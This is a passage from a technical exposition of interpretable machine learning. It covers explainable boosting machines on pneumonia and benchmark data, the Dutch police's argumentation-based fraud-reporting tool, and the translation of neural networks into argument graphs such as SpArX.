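| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total | −1.06 | −0.76 | −0.46 |
| Probability of death | 26% | 32% | 39% |

The last two columns show the two repairs that Caruana and colleagues suggest. Doctors can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither repair requires retraining or changes the other curves.

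We can't tell from the records which repair is right, because few of the asthma patients in them went without intensive care. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the number. Testing wouldn't help either, because the asthma patients in the test set received the same care. A repaired model would probably score slightly worse on them, although it would be safer to use. Any accuracy comparison on records from the same source has this problem, since a model scores better by reproducing patterns created by past treatment.

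The other curves revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project hadn't noticed either pattern. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as 0.

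### An exact account of the model

The table is faithful because it contains the whole calculation. A LIME or SHAP explanation of a neural network may also be a sum, but the network doesn't produce its output by adding up those numbers.

As with the CORELS rules, the contributions don't necessarily describe causes. The trained model does subtract from the risk score for asthma, but asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the first reflects retirement and a change of health insurance, and whether the second reflects doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out overfitting or the influence of other variables. A curve this detailed looks like a medical finding, so readers of a white-box model may be more tempted to draw causal conclusions than users of a black box, who see no curve.

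How a model divides its score among its terms is also partly a convention. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a study of ground movement in earthquakes, gives the example of a model with a constant of 5, one curve and one surface. Raising the constant to 8, lowering the curve by 1 everywhere and lowering the surface by 2 everywhere changes the value of each term but leaves every prediction the same. EBMs deal with this by shifting every term so that its average is zero.

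Making each term average zero removes the arbitrary constants but not all the ambiguity. Part of the age curve could still move into the surface for age and cancer without changing either term's average or any prediction. Fitting the curves before the surfaces makes this less likely, but someone who wants the full effect of age still has to read the age curve together with every surface that includes age.

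### Correlated features and thousands of terms

Caruana and colleagues also trained a much larger model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 features and more than 4,400 terms, so for a given patient they show only the six terms that add the most to that patient's risk.

For one patient, the model gives a 93% chance of readmission. Four of the top six terms count inpatient visits over the patient's whole history and over the last 12, six and three months. They add 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21, which together triple the odds. A visit last month is included in all four counts, so the 0.21 for the last three months is not the separate effect of recent visits. If someone removed that feature and retrained the model, the other three terms would probably increase to make up most of the 0.21.

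The six terms also leave out most of the calculation. The model starts from a score of about −2.3, so the patient's terms must add up to roughly 4.95 to give a 93% risk. The top six contribute 1.49, or about 30% of that, and thousands of smaller terms contribute the rest. The full model is still exact, but a doctor who reads only the six terms gets a partial explanation of the kind critics object to in post hoc methods.

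Even a few surfaces can be difficult to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces EBMs learn are often too irregular for people to interpret or check against what they know, and replaces them with simple bell-shaped ones. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to those with pairwise interactions. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate EBM first and then letting experts remove terms, which it acknowledges may reduce accuracy. Both methods may lose accuracy in making a white-box model readable, beyond any lost by choosing a white-box model in the first place.

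### How accurate the pneumonia model was

Caruana and colleagues report these AUCs for the two hospital tasks:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. Its lead over the two black boxes on pneumonia is small enough to be due to chance. With about 470 deaths among the test patients, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than this implies because every model was tested on the same patients.

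The table doesn't include the neural network that the original project rejected. If that network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, its AUC was around 0.86, about the same as the additive model's. So the white-box model probably recovered most or all of the accuracy that the project lost on this dataset by rejecting the network. Nobody reported whether it would also have closed the much larger gap on the other dataset.

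Most of the improvement over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of the curves. Logistic regression used age bands and similar categories that medical experts had chosen. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same categories, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Comparisons on 51 datasets

EBMs have done well in other small comparisons. Liyanage and Thayasivam quote a benchmark from the EBM software's own documentation that compares the EBM with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The EBM scored 0.928 on predicting income, against 0.927 for XGBoost, and 0.898 on heart disease, against 0.851. Both scored 0.981 on credit card fraud. But three datasets are too few to support a general claim, and developers tend to pick examples that suit their software.

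Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, kept 51 that were realistic prediction tasks, and tried up to 201 settings for most models. CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, ranked highest among single tuned models. The EBM ranked below all the boosted trees but above random forests, and far above linear models. The ratings imply that CatBoost would beat the EBM in about 80% of comparisons.

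The gap varies widely between tasks. These are the results for eight of the 51 tasks, with all three models tuned. Higher AUC and lower error are better.

| Task | Measure | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| Risk on home equity loans | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| Consumer credit risk | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Health insurance expenses | error | 6,085 | 4,500 | 4,518 |
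| Use of a coupon offered to drivers | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.843 |
| House prices | error | 0.325 | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| Diamond prices | error | 1,143 | 614 | 521 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | error | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.33 |

On the first four tasks, the EBM is almost as accurate as CatBoost. These tasks include medical and credit data, the areas where people most often demand explanations. On the last four, CatBoost is clearly better, but the EBM still achieves between 67% and 85% of CatBoost's improvement over the linear model.

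One likely reason for the larger gaps is that an EBM normally leaves out interactions among three or more features. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) compares an EBM with a boosted model that includes them. The new model's error was 32% lower on the aerofoil data and 24% lower on data about the energy efficiency of buildings, but there was no real difference on concrete strength or diabetes. These datasets were also used to develop the new model, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

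The same study includes artificial problems in which the correct answer is known. In one, 88% of the variation came from an interaction among three features, so no combination of single-feature curves and pairwise interactions could explain more than 12%. On a scale where always guessing the average scores 1, the EBM's error was 0.98 and the new model's was 0.09. A three-way interaction is much harder to draw than a two-way one, which fits on a heat map, so accuracy and readability conflict in such cases.

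### Tabular foundation models

The most accurate models for tables are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many artificial tables. Given a new table, the network takes in the rows with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the rest without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters, which came first on TabArena in September 2026 along with a slower variant.

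Prior Labs didn't include the EBM in its comparison, but the results for CatBoost give an idea of how much the best models have improved. In 2025, the best model on each dataset had on average 7.8% less error than tuned CatBoost. By September 2026, it had 16.3% less. The EBM was already 15% behind the best scores in 2025, and that gap can only have grown as they improved.

These percentages can exaggerate the practical difference. They use 1 − AUC as the error, so on an airline satisfaction dataset where CatBoost has an AUC of 0.995 and the EBM has 0.986, CatBoost counts as having 64% less error. Prior Labs makes a similar point about two datasets on which its model looks weak despite an AUC above 0.997.

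A hospital would also want to know how a model performs on patients from hospitals that weren't in the training data. TabArena leaves out such tasks. Prior Labs tested its model on a newer benchmark that includes them and found that it led overall, but more conventional neural networks, tuned and combined, did best on data split by group or by time. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, its model matched them.

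Foundation models may also help improve white-box models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose the interactions to include in an additive model. An EBM with four of these interactions ranked above the other interpretable models in the study and narrowed the gap with the black-box models.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction comes from weights on the training examples, which show a reader how much each example counted. Average accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.87%, compared with 83.33% for the strongest version of the original model. Only the last step is white-box, because a neural network still determines which examples are similar, and the weights don't show how.

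### The Rashomon set

Rudin explains why a readable model can often match a black box by pointing to the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a class of models F, an error measure L and a tolerance ε, it is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε},

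where L* is the lowest error of any model in F.

If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose that 1% of the models in F are within the tolerance and that 500 simple models are scattered through F at random. The chance that at least one of the 500 is within the tolerance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If only one model in a million is within the tolerance, that chance falls to about 0.05%.

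Simple models aren't scattered at random, so the argument also requires that a simple model be close to at least some of the accurate ones. The artificial three-way problem doesn't meet this condition for additive models with pairwise terms. However many accurate models exist for that problem, none has that form, although a short formula with a three-way term might do very well.

The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. Whether someone dies of pneumonia, defaults on a loan or gets arrested again depends on many things that nobody recorded, and a more elaborate model can't make up for missing information. This is consistent with the CORELS results, in which three rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS. By contrast, the noise from an aerofoil follows fairly closely from the physical measurements, so capturing more of the detail keeps making a model more accurate.

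Nobody can count the models in a realistic Rashomon set, so researchers look for indirect signs of its size. One is that very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy, as they did on the pneumonia data. Even then, a white-box model can be less accurate. On the airline satisfaction data in TabArena, ten tuned black boxes, including forests, boosted trees and neural networks, all had AUCs between 0.993 and 0.995, but the EBM reached only 0.986. Someone who wants to know whether a white-box model is good enough for a task has to build one and test it.

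Building a simple model can also be difficult, because the argument shows only that one probably exists. CORELS could finish its search on the Broward data because it had few conditions to choose from, but with thousands it might never finish.

A large Rashomon set also creates a choice that accuracy can't settle. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained two EBMs to predict income, the second with a penalty for giving men and women different rates of positive predictions. Their AUCs were 0.929 and 0.928, but sex was the fourth most important feature in the first model and the tenth in the second. An organisation that trains a single black box makes this choice without noticing it, whereas people who can read both models can debate which to use.

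### Images, sound, text and coded features

Rudin limits her claim to well-processed data with meaningful features, and *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) repeats this condition. Meaningful features aren't always enough. The EBM does badly compared with the black boxes on the aerofoil data, which consist of five physical measurements that any engineer would recognise.

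An additive model is of little use when its individual features aren't meaningful. The same pixel may be part of a bird's beak in one photograph and part of the sky in the next, so a reader learns nothing from a curve for that pixel. Adding terms for pairs of pixels would not solve this, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion possible pairs, and recognising a beak involves many pixels at once. Sound has the same problem, since a single point in a recording means nothing without the points around it. With text, an additive model can give each word a weight, but it ignores word order, which often determines what a sentence means.

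TabArena excludes data derived from images, sound and text, so its results don't apply to those kinds of data. It includes some tables whose columns are hard to interpret, such as a drug-design dataset with about 1,000 coded features. On that dataset, the EBM's error was 0.859, against 0.773 for CatBoost and 0.805 for a random forest. On data like these, the white-box model is less accurate, and its curves would mean little to most readers.

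People can sometimes supply the missing features themselves. The pneumonia dataset includes findings from chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe, which someone recorded after looking at the images. The additive model uses these findings like any other feature and doesn't process the X-rays. To automate the reading of the X-rays, developers would normally use a neural network, and the readable model would then take the output of a black box as input.

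## The Dutch police's fraud intake system and formal argumentation

A readable model can work with free text if another component first turns the text into facts. Since September 2019, the Dutch police have used such a system to help people report online trade fraud, such as web shops that take money and deliver nothing. Its reasoning component uses formal argumentation, building arguments for and against each possible piece of advice and computing which arguments to accept.

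### What the tool asks and advises

When the tool was launched, the police's national reporting centre for internet fraud received about 42,000 reports a year about online buying and selling. In roughly 10,000 of these, an officer studied the report and found no crime, according to Security Management's *hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*. During one heatwave, dozens of people reported a web shop that had sold them air conditioners and couldn't deliver because its supplier in China had let it down. Dutch law defines fraud as misleading people through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. The shop hadn't deceived anyone, so its customers had a contract dispute and needed legal advice rather than help from the police.

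Other reports left out important facts. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, gives the invented example of someone who agrees to buy a PlayStation from a seller on eBay and hasn't received it two weeks later. The complaint omits whether the buyer paid. With the old web form, an analyst often had to contact the person who filed such a report and ask.

Users of the tool describe what happened in their own words. The tool looks for basic facts in the text, such as whether they paid, and asks them to confirm or correct what it found. It then asks for any missing facts and advises them to continue with the report or go elsewhere, such as to a legal help desk. According to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register last changed in November 2025, people can ignore the advice, and the police process every report they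 receive, whatever the tool advised.

By 2024, people had used the tool more than 300,000 times. Analysts still assess the submitted reports, usually without considering the tool's advice, and their assessments match it in about 85% of cases, according to Odekerken. Some disagreements arise because the analyst decides later and knows more, for example that the police have since found the web shop to be fraudulent. The 85% covers only submitted reports, so it leaves out anyone who was wrongly advised not to report and followed that advice. Users gave the tool an average of 4.3 out of 5 in a poll that appeared straight after use, before they could know whether the advice was right.

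### Arguments and attacks

The theory behind the tool starts from abstract argumentation frameworks, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework consists of a set of arguments, without their content, and a list of which arguments attack which. The problem is to work out from the attacks alone which arguments a reasonable person could accept together.

Dung proposed several answers, called semantics. The police use the most cautious of the standard ones, the grounded semantics. A set of arguments S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some argument in S attacks that attacker. The grounded extension is the set that results from this procedure:

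1. Start with the empty set.
2. Add every argument that the current set defends.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The first round adds the arguments that nothing attacks, because they need no defence.

Odekerken illustrates attacks with a buyer who pays for a bicycle after the seller sends him a tracking code. Three days later the bicycle hasn't arrived, and he argues that he is a victim of fraud (argument a). A police officer replies that the postal company is on strike, so the bicycle will still come (argument b). Since b attacks a and nothing attacks b, the grounded extension contains only b.

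Now suppose somebody attacks b by pointing out that the strike ended before the seller claims to have posted the bicycle (argument c). The first round adds c, and the second adds a, because c attacks the only argument against a. The officer's argument is now rejected and John's is accepted again.

If two arguments attack each other and no others are involved, the first round adds neither and the procedure stops. Some other semantics allow a person to accept either one. Odekerken chose the grounded semantics because a system should be able to refrain from drawing a conclusion when wrong decisions have serious consequences, as they do in law enforcement.

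### Building arguments from facts and rules

Dung's frameworks take the arguments and the attacks between them as given. ASPIC+, a formalism that Henry Prakken and others developed, generates them from facts and rules. The police version uses only defeasible rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, then usually this follows".

Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, define two ways to make an argument:

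- Every known fact is an argument for itself.
- If a rule has the form p₁, …, pₘ ⇒ c, and there are arguments for all of p₁ to pₘ, then together with the rule they form an argument for c. They become its subarguments.

One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts a conclusion that the other reached by a rule, either at the end or at an earlier step. Nothing can attack a fact. If experts rank the rules, an attack fails when the last rule in the attacking argument ranks below the last rule in the part it attacks. The police treat all the rules in the fraud tool as equally strong, so every attack succeeds.

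Their worked example concerns a suspicious web shop and has four rules:

- If the shop's address resembles that of a popular shop, it is usually typosquatting, meaning that its address is a deliberate misspelling.
- If the shop is typosquatting, it is usually deceptive.
- If its prices are unrealistically low, it is usually deceptive.
- If it is registered with a trustmark company, it is usually not deceptive.

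The system starts with no facts and therefore no arguments. Suppose an investigator first notices that the address resembles a popular shop's. This creates three arguments, which are the fact itself (A₁), an inference from A₁ to typosquatting (A₂), and an inference from A₂ to deception (A₃). No argument attacks any of them, so the grounded extension contains all three, and the system concludes that the shop is deceptive.

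Next, the investigator finds that the shop has a trust mark (T₁), which supports T₂, the argument that the shop is not deceptive. A₃ and T₂ now attack each other. The system still accepts that the shop is typosquatting but no longer draws a conclusion about deception. If the experts had ranked the trust mark rule above the typosquatting rule, T₂ would have defeated A₃ and the system would have concluded that the shop was not deceptive.

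Finally, the investigator discovers that the address is the company's own name. This fact, N, contradicts typosquatting, so it attacks A₂ and A₃, which depends on A₂. Because N is a fact, A₂ can't attack it in return. N also defends T₂ by attacking A₃, the only argument against T₂. The system now accepts that the shop is not deceptive.

| Facts so far | Accepted arguments | Status of "deceptive" | Status of "not deceptive" |
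|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable |
| similar address | A₁, A₂, A₃ | defended | unsatisfiable |
| also a trust mark | A₁, A₂, T₁ | blocked | blocked |
| also no typosquatting | A₁, T₁, N, T₂ | out | defended |

The last two columns use the four statuses that Odekerken and colleagues define. A statement is unsatisfiable if there is no argument for it, and defended if the grounded extension contains an argument for it. It is out if there are arguments for it but accepted arguments defeat them all. It is blocked if there are arguments for it, none of them is accepted, and accepted arguments do not defeat them all.

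A yes/no output would not distinguish between "unsatisfiable", "out" and "blocked", although they call for different responses. A blocked conclusion means the evidence conflicts, so a person may need to look at the case. An unsatisfiable one may only mean that nobody has asked the right question yet.

### When to stop asking questions

The statuses in the last row of the table could still change. If the investigator found that the prices were unrealistically low, there would be a new argument for deception. This argument and T₂ would attack each other, blocking both conclusions. But if the prices turned out to be normal, no further fact could change either status.

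A statement is stable if it has the same status under every consistent set of facts that includes the ones already known. The fraud tool checks the stability of seven possible pieces of advice, such as accepting the complaint, consulting a human expert or treating the matter as a civil case. It stops asking questions once it finds all seven stable.

Relevance determines which questions are still worth asking. Consider the sets of further facts that would make a statement stable and that contain nothing superfluous. A fact is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets. If the only known fact is the similar address, two such sets would settle that the shop is deceptive:

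- The shop has no trust mark and is typosquatting.
- The shop has no trust mark and its prices are unrealistically low.

All three remaining questions are therefore relevant. If the investigator learns that there is no trust mark and that the prices are too low, she doesn't need to investigate the typosquatting. Even if she found no typosquatting, the argument from the prices would remain.

Relevance doesn't determine which question to ask first. Suppose the investigator knows only that the address is similar and that it isn't typosquatting, and wants to settle the status of "deceptive". The trust mark and the prices are both relevant. If she asks about the prices first and they are normal, she can stop, because nothing else could establish deception. If she asks about the trust mark first, she will have to ask about the prices too, whatever the answer. The fraud tool uses a fixed order of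 priority to select the highest-ranked question that is still relevant. Odekerken suggests that future systems could learn a better order from earlier conversations.

The real rule set is larger than the example but still small, with 43 rules and 15 facts that the tool can ask about. Each fact may be true, false or unknown, which would give 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, states of knowledge. The developers reduced this to about 5.4 million by marking some facts as incompatible. For instance, people who haven't ordered anything can't have received false proof of delivery, so the tool doesn't ask them about it.

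A decision tree could also ask questions one at a time. According to the Algorithm Register, an argumentation system has two advantages over a simple tree: it can explain which legal rules led to a question, and why it doesn't need to ask another.

### Complexity and approximation

Odekerken and colleagues' method computes a statement's status from known facts quickly, even though the number of arguments can grow exponentially with the number of rules. It keeps track of the rules instead of listing the arguments, and it runs in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

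Stability is harder because the system has to consider every possible set of further facts. Odekerken and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete. To show that a conclusion isn't stable, someone only has to name further facts that would change it, and a computer can check them quickly. Showing that it is stable means ruling out all such sets, and there may be no short way to do that. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide stability in polynomial time for every set of rules.

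Relevance is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which puts it one level higher in the standard classification of hard problems. To show that the question about prices is relevant, someone has to find a set of further answers that makes the conclusion stable but no longer does so if the answer about prices is removed. Even someone who guessed the right set would have to solve a stability problem to check it.

These results describe the worst case, and the police's rules are far from it. Odekerken and colleagues tested exact algorithms on 351 sets of answers generated for the fraud rules. Finding which statements were stable took about 0.1 seconds per set. Deciding whether one question was relevant took 0.17 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most. Finding all the relevant questions took noticeably longer, especially near the start of a conversation, when the tool has few facts.

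The relevance algorithm could be too slow for a much larger rule set. The fraud rules involve 60 statements, counting negations. On artificial rule sets with 90 statements and no ranking of rules, the algorithm solved all 75 test problems within ten minutes each. With 150 statements, it solved only 13 of 75.

The police tool predates these exact algorithms and detects stability with an earlier, approximate method, which took 1.7 milliseconds on average in Odekerken's tests. Any conclusion the method labels stable is stable, but it can miss some stable conclusions. When Odekerken and colleagues compared it with their exact algorithm on data from the fraud rules, the two took about the same time, and the earlier method mislabelled 69 of 1,689 conclusions, or about 4%. The tool may therefore ask a question whose answer can't change the conclusion, but this method won't make it stop too early.

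When this approximation misses a stable conclusion, the only effect is a longer conversation, whereas a surrogate model can give the wrong reason for an output. The tool also uses an approximate method to choose its questions. Odekerken reports that this method works well for the fraud rules but hasn't tested its accuracy on other rule sets.

### The explanation people receive

An explanation is most needed when the tool advises someone not to file a report. In Odekerken's example, the explanation is that fraud is unlikely because the web shop is on the trusted list.

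A person wrote this explanation in advance. Starting with no facts, the developers computed every minimal set of answers that makes "reject the complaint" a stable conclusion. There were few enough sets to write an explanation for each by hand. When the tool gives this advice, it compares the user's answers with the sets and shows the explanation for the first match.

If the text describes its set correctly, the explanation is faithful. The facts in the set are enough to produce the advice under the rules the tool actually applies, whatever else the person might add, and all of them are needed. The set resembles an anchor without exceptions, which Günther and colleagues found informative even to someone who knows nothing else about the model. A person who thinks the shop is wrongly on the trusted list also knows what to dispute.

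The explanation gives the decisive facts but still omits the rules that connect them and the counterarguments that failed. If two sets match, the tool shows only one text, so a person who gets the fact in that text corrected may receive the same advice again for the other reason. Someone also has to revise the texts whenever the rules change, because an outdated text could give a reason that no longer applies.

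With argumentation, the tool could give fuller explanations by showing the whole argument for its advice, or that argument together with those that attack it. *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police* (Borg and Bex, 2021) applies a general framework for such explanations to several police systems, whose users include analysts and members of the public. But Odekerken notes that short explanations are difficult to generate automatically for people whose language skills vary widely. The police commissioned TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to study whether people could understand and use the tool, and followed its recommendations on language and design.

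### Where the rules and facts come from

The developers wrote the rules with experts from the police fraud centre and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service. The rules for fraud were relatively straightforward because the criminal code defines fraud. Exceptions were harder because experts without a background in logic struggled to foresee the effects of an attack between arguments.

One problem arose when the police extended the rules to attempted fraud, where the buyer realises in time that the seller won't deliver and doesn't pay. For completed fraud, buyers are supposed to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting it. The experts found it hard to say whether this rule should also apply to someone who never paid. If the rule attacks the conclusion that fraud took place, it needn't affect attempts, but if it attacks the conclusion that the police should accept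 the complaint, it may exclude them too.

The developers responded by building an interface that displays the rules and shows how adding or removing a fact changes the conclusions. They also gave the experts sample cases and asked whether each was fraud, attempted fraud or still unclear. So even with only 43 rules, the experts couldn't predict how the rules would work together just by reading each one. The system became easier for them to follow once they could experiment with it.

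A separate component extracts the facts from the complaint. The developers tried machine learning for this but chose regular expressions, which are fixed patterns for searching text. These can misread an unusual sentence, so people see the extracted facts and can correct them. This check matters because the argumentation component treats every fact as certain. If the software wrongly records that someone paid and the person overlooks it, no argument can challenge the mistake. The explanation would then accurately describe the system's reasoning, but that reasoning would start from a false fact.

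The list of trusted shops comes from another police system, which helps analysts decide whether a suspicious web shop is honest. This system uses argumentation to establish facts about the shop, such as whether it displays a fake trust mark, and then compares the shop with earlier cases. An analyst has to check its advice. If a dishonest shop were listed as trusted, the fraud tool might advise all its customers not to report it. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes two other police applications that were still in development during Odekerken's thesis work. One helps officers choose among more than 600 types of crime, and the other is a flexible to-do list.

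The developers had also tried to use machine learning to predict the right advice directly from the complaint. The results were unsatisfactory because the method ignored missing information, and its advice was hard to explain. Training a model to choose follow-up questions would have required reliably labelled complaints, which didn't exist, partly because analysts often hadn't had time to ask everything that mattered. The project therefore provides no fair comparison of accuracy between argumentation and a black box, but it does show that experts can sometimes write a usable white-box model when there isn't enough good data to train any model.

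### Two experiments on trust

*Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments that used a mock version of the tool to test whether an explanation makes people more willing to trust it. Participants went through the steps of reporting an online fraud and all received the same recommendation. The researchers randomly varied the explanation, then asked participants to decide whether to file a report.

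The first experiment, with 717 people, compared three types of explanation. A procedural explanation described how the algorithm worked, a rationale gave the reasons for the recommendation, and a combined explanation did both. Any explanation greatly increased trust, with little difference between the types. In the second experiment, with 1,005 people, telling participants what else they could do to get the outcome they wanted had a small positive effect.

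The published version, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), adds that explanations made people more likely to follow the recommendation. It suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

If that is right, higher trust is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. The experiments compared different kinds of explanation but did not compare true explanations with false ones, so a plausible but unfaithful reason might have raised trust just as much. Because everyone received the same recommendation, the experiments also couldn't show whether explanations help people distinguish good advice from bad.

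The police used the early findings to change the real tool. According to Utrecht University's *ALGOPOL* (2021), 72% of people whom the tool had advised not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, only 9.4% did when they received reasons for the recommendation. Nieuwenhuizen therefore rewrote the tool's texts to include specific reasons, such as that the shop was on the police's trusted list or that the person hadn't waited long enough.

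The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the participants in the experiment were using a mock tool, while many of the real users had lost money. In early 2021, there were no results yet from the change in practice. Fewer reports would be good only if the tool's advice was right. If the tool wrongly classified a shop as trustworthy, a more persuasive explanation could discourage a victim from filing a report that the police needed.

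Professionals may respond differently. *'Just like I thought'* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers and found that explanations had no effect on their trust, but that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgement. In her dissertation, defended in September 2025, Nieuwenhuizen questions whether transparency automatically produces trust. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* summarises her conclusion that no single form of transparency suits the public, regulators and journalists alike. A fraud victim may need only the decisive fact, but someone auditing the tool would need the 43 rules and the patterns that extract the facts.

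## Argument graphs and neural networks: SpArX and Deep Arguing

Experts wrote the rules of the police's fraud tool by hand, and under its semantics an argument is either accepted or not. Neural networks learn from data and compute with numbers. SpArX and Deep Arguing combine argument graphs with neural networks in different ways. SpArX compresses a trained network and rewrites it as an argument graph, which serves as a post hoc explanation of the network. Deep Arguing uses an argument graph as the last stage of the model itself. Both methods need graphs in which arguments have degrees of strength.

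### Arguments with numerical strengths

The usual choice is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. "Bipolar" means that arguments can support one another as well as attack. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, uses a version with four components:

- a set of arguments
- a set of directed edges between them
- a starting score from 0 to 1 for each argument, which is its strength before anything else is taken into account
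- a weight for each edge, negative for an attack and positive for a support

A gradual semantics is a method for calculating each argument's final strength from these components. In the simplest version used here, it is

strength = max(0, starting score + Σ weight × strength of the attacker or supporter).

Suppose an argument has a starting score of 0.2. Its supporter has strength 0.5 and an edge weight of 0.8, and its attacker has strength 0.6 and an edge weight of −0.5. The final strength is

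0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.3.

Potyka uses a different formula that keeps every strength between 0 and 1. It converts the starting score to log-odds, adds the same weighted sum and converts the total back to a strength, much as logistic regression does. Here the log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, the weighted sum is 0.1, and the final strength is about 0.22.

So the same graph gives 0.30 under one semantics and 0.22 under the other, and nothing in the graph determines which is right. Potyka proves that his version has properties people would expect of a debate. For instance, an extra attacker never makes an argument stronger, and an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. But if the graph is meant to represent a neural network, the semantics has to match the network's arithmetic.

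### Rewriting a network exactly

A multilayer perceptron is the standard type of neural network, with neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. Potyka pointed out that this calculation is also a gradual semantics for an argument graph. Each neuron becomes an argument, each negative weight an attack and each positive weight a support. With the logistic activation function, a bias of θ becomes a starting score of 1/(1 + e^−θ), so a bias of 0 becomes 0.5. The arguments' final strengths then equal the neurons' outputs for every input.

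The lender that approves people with either a credit card (x₁) or a car loan (x₂), but not both, makes a small example. A network with two hidden neurons can compute its decisions:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + h₂

In the corresponding graph, the card supports h₁ and attacks h₂, the loan does the reverse, and both hidden arguments support approval. For the applicant with both debts, each hidden argument has strength 1 − 1 = 0, so approval has strength 0. If she had only the card, h₁ and approval would both have strength 1. The graph shows that either debt alone leads to approval and that the two cancel each other, which the SHAP values did not show.

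Another network makes the same decisions using h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and output = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂). Its graph is different because both debts support both hidden arguments and h₂ attacks approval. An argument graph like this therefore describes how one particular network computes its output, and an equally accurate network might have a different graph.

The second network's activation function, max(0, x), is called ReLU and has no inverse, so converting biases to starting scores requires a convention. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, adopt the convention from SpArX, which turns every negative bias into a starting score of 0. The −1 in h₂ would then disappear, h₂ would equal h₁, and the graph would refuse everybody. One easy repair is to add an argument that always has strength 1 and attacks h₂ with weight −1. Without such a repair, the translation is exact for the logistic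 function but not for every ReLU network.

The words "attack" and "support" can mislead too. Analysts often rescale features so that below-average values are negative, and a negative value multiplied by a negative weight raises the next neuron's output. A link labelled an attack can therefore strengthen its target. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by defining a link as a support if its weight times the sending neuron's actual output is positive, and as an attack if the product is negative. The same link can then be a support for one applicant and an attack for another.

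Even a perfect translation of a neural network into an argument graph may not help a reader. A modest network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 12,100 weights, so its graph has 12,100 attacks and supports. Potyka concedes that networks remain hard to understand "due to their size and density".

The hidden arguments also lack content. *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) makes this objection to treating neurons as arguments. An argument in the police's system has a conclusion that an officer can read, such as "the shop is deceptive", whereas a hidden neuron has only a number. In the lender's first network, h₁ means "has a card but no loan", but a neuron that combines 100 others rarely has such a simple meaning.

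### How SpArX compresses a network

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, deal with the problem of size by shrinking the network before translating it:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record the output of every hidden neuron for every case.
2. Within each layer, group the neurons whose outputs are similar. The user decides how many groups to keep.
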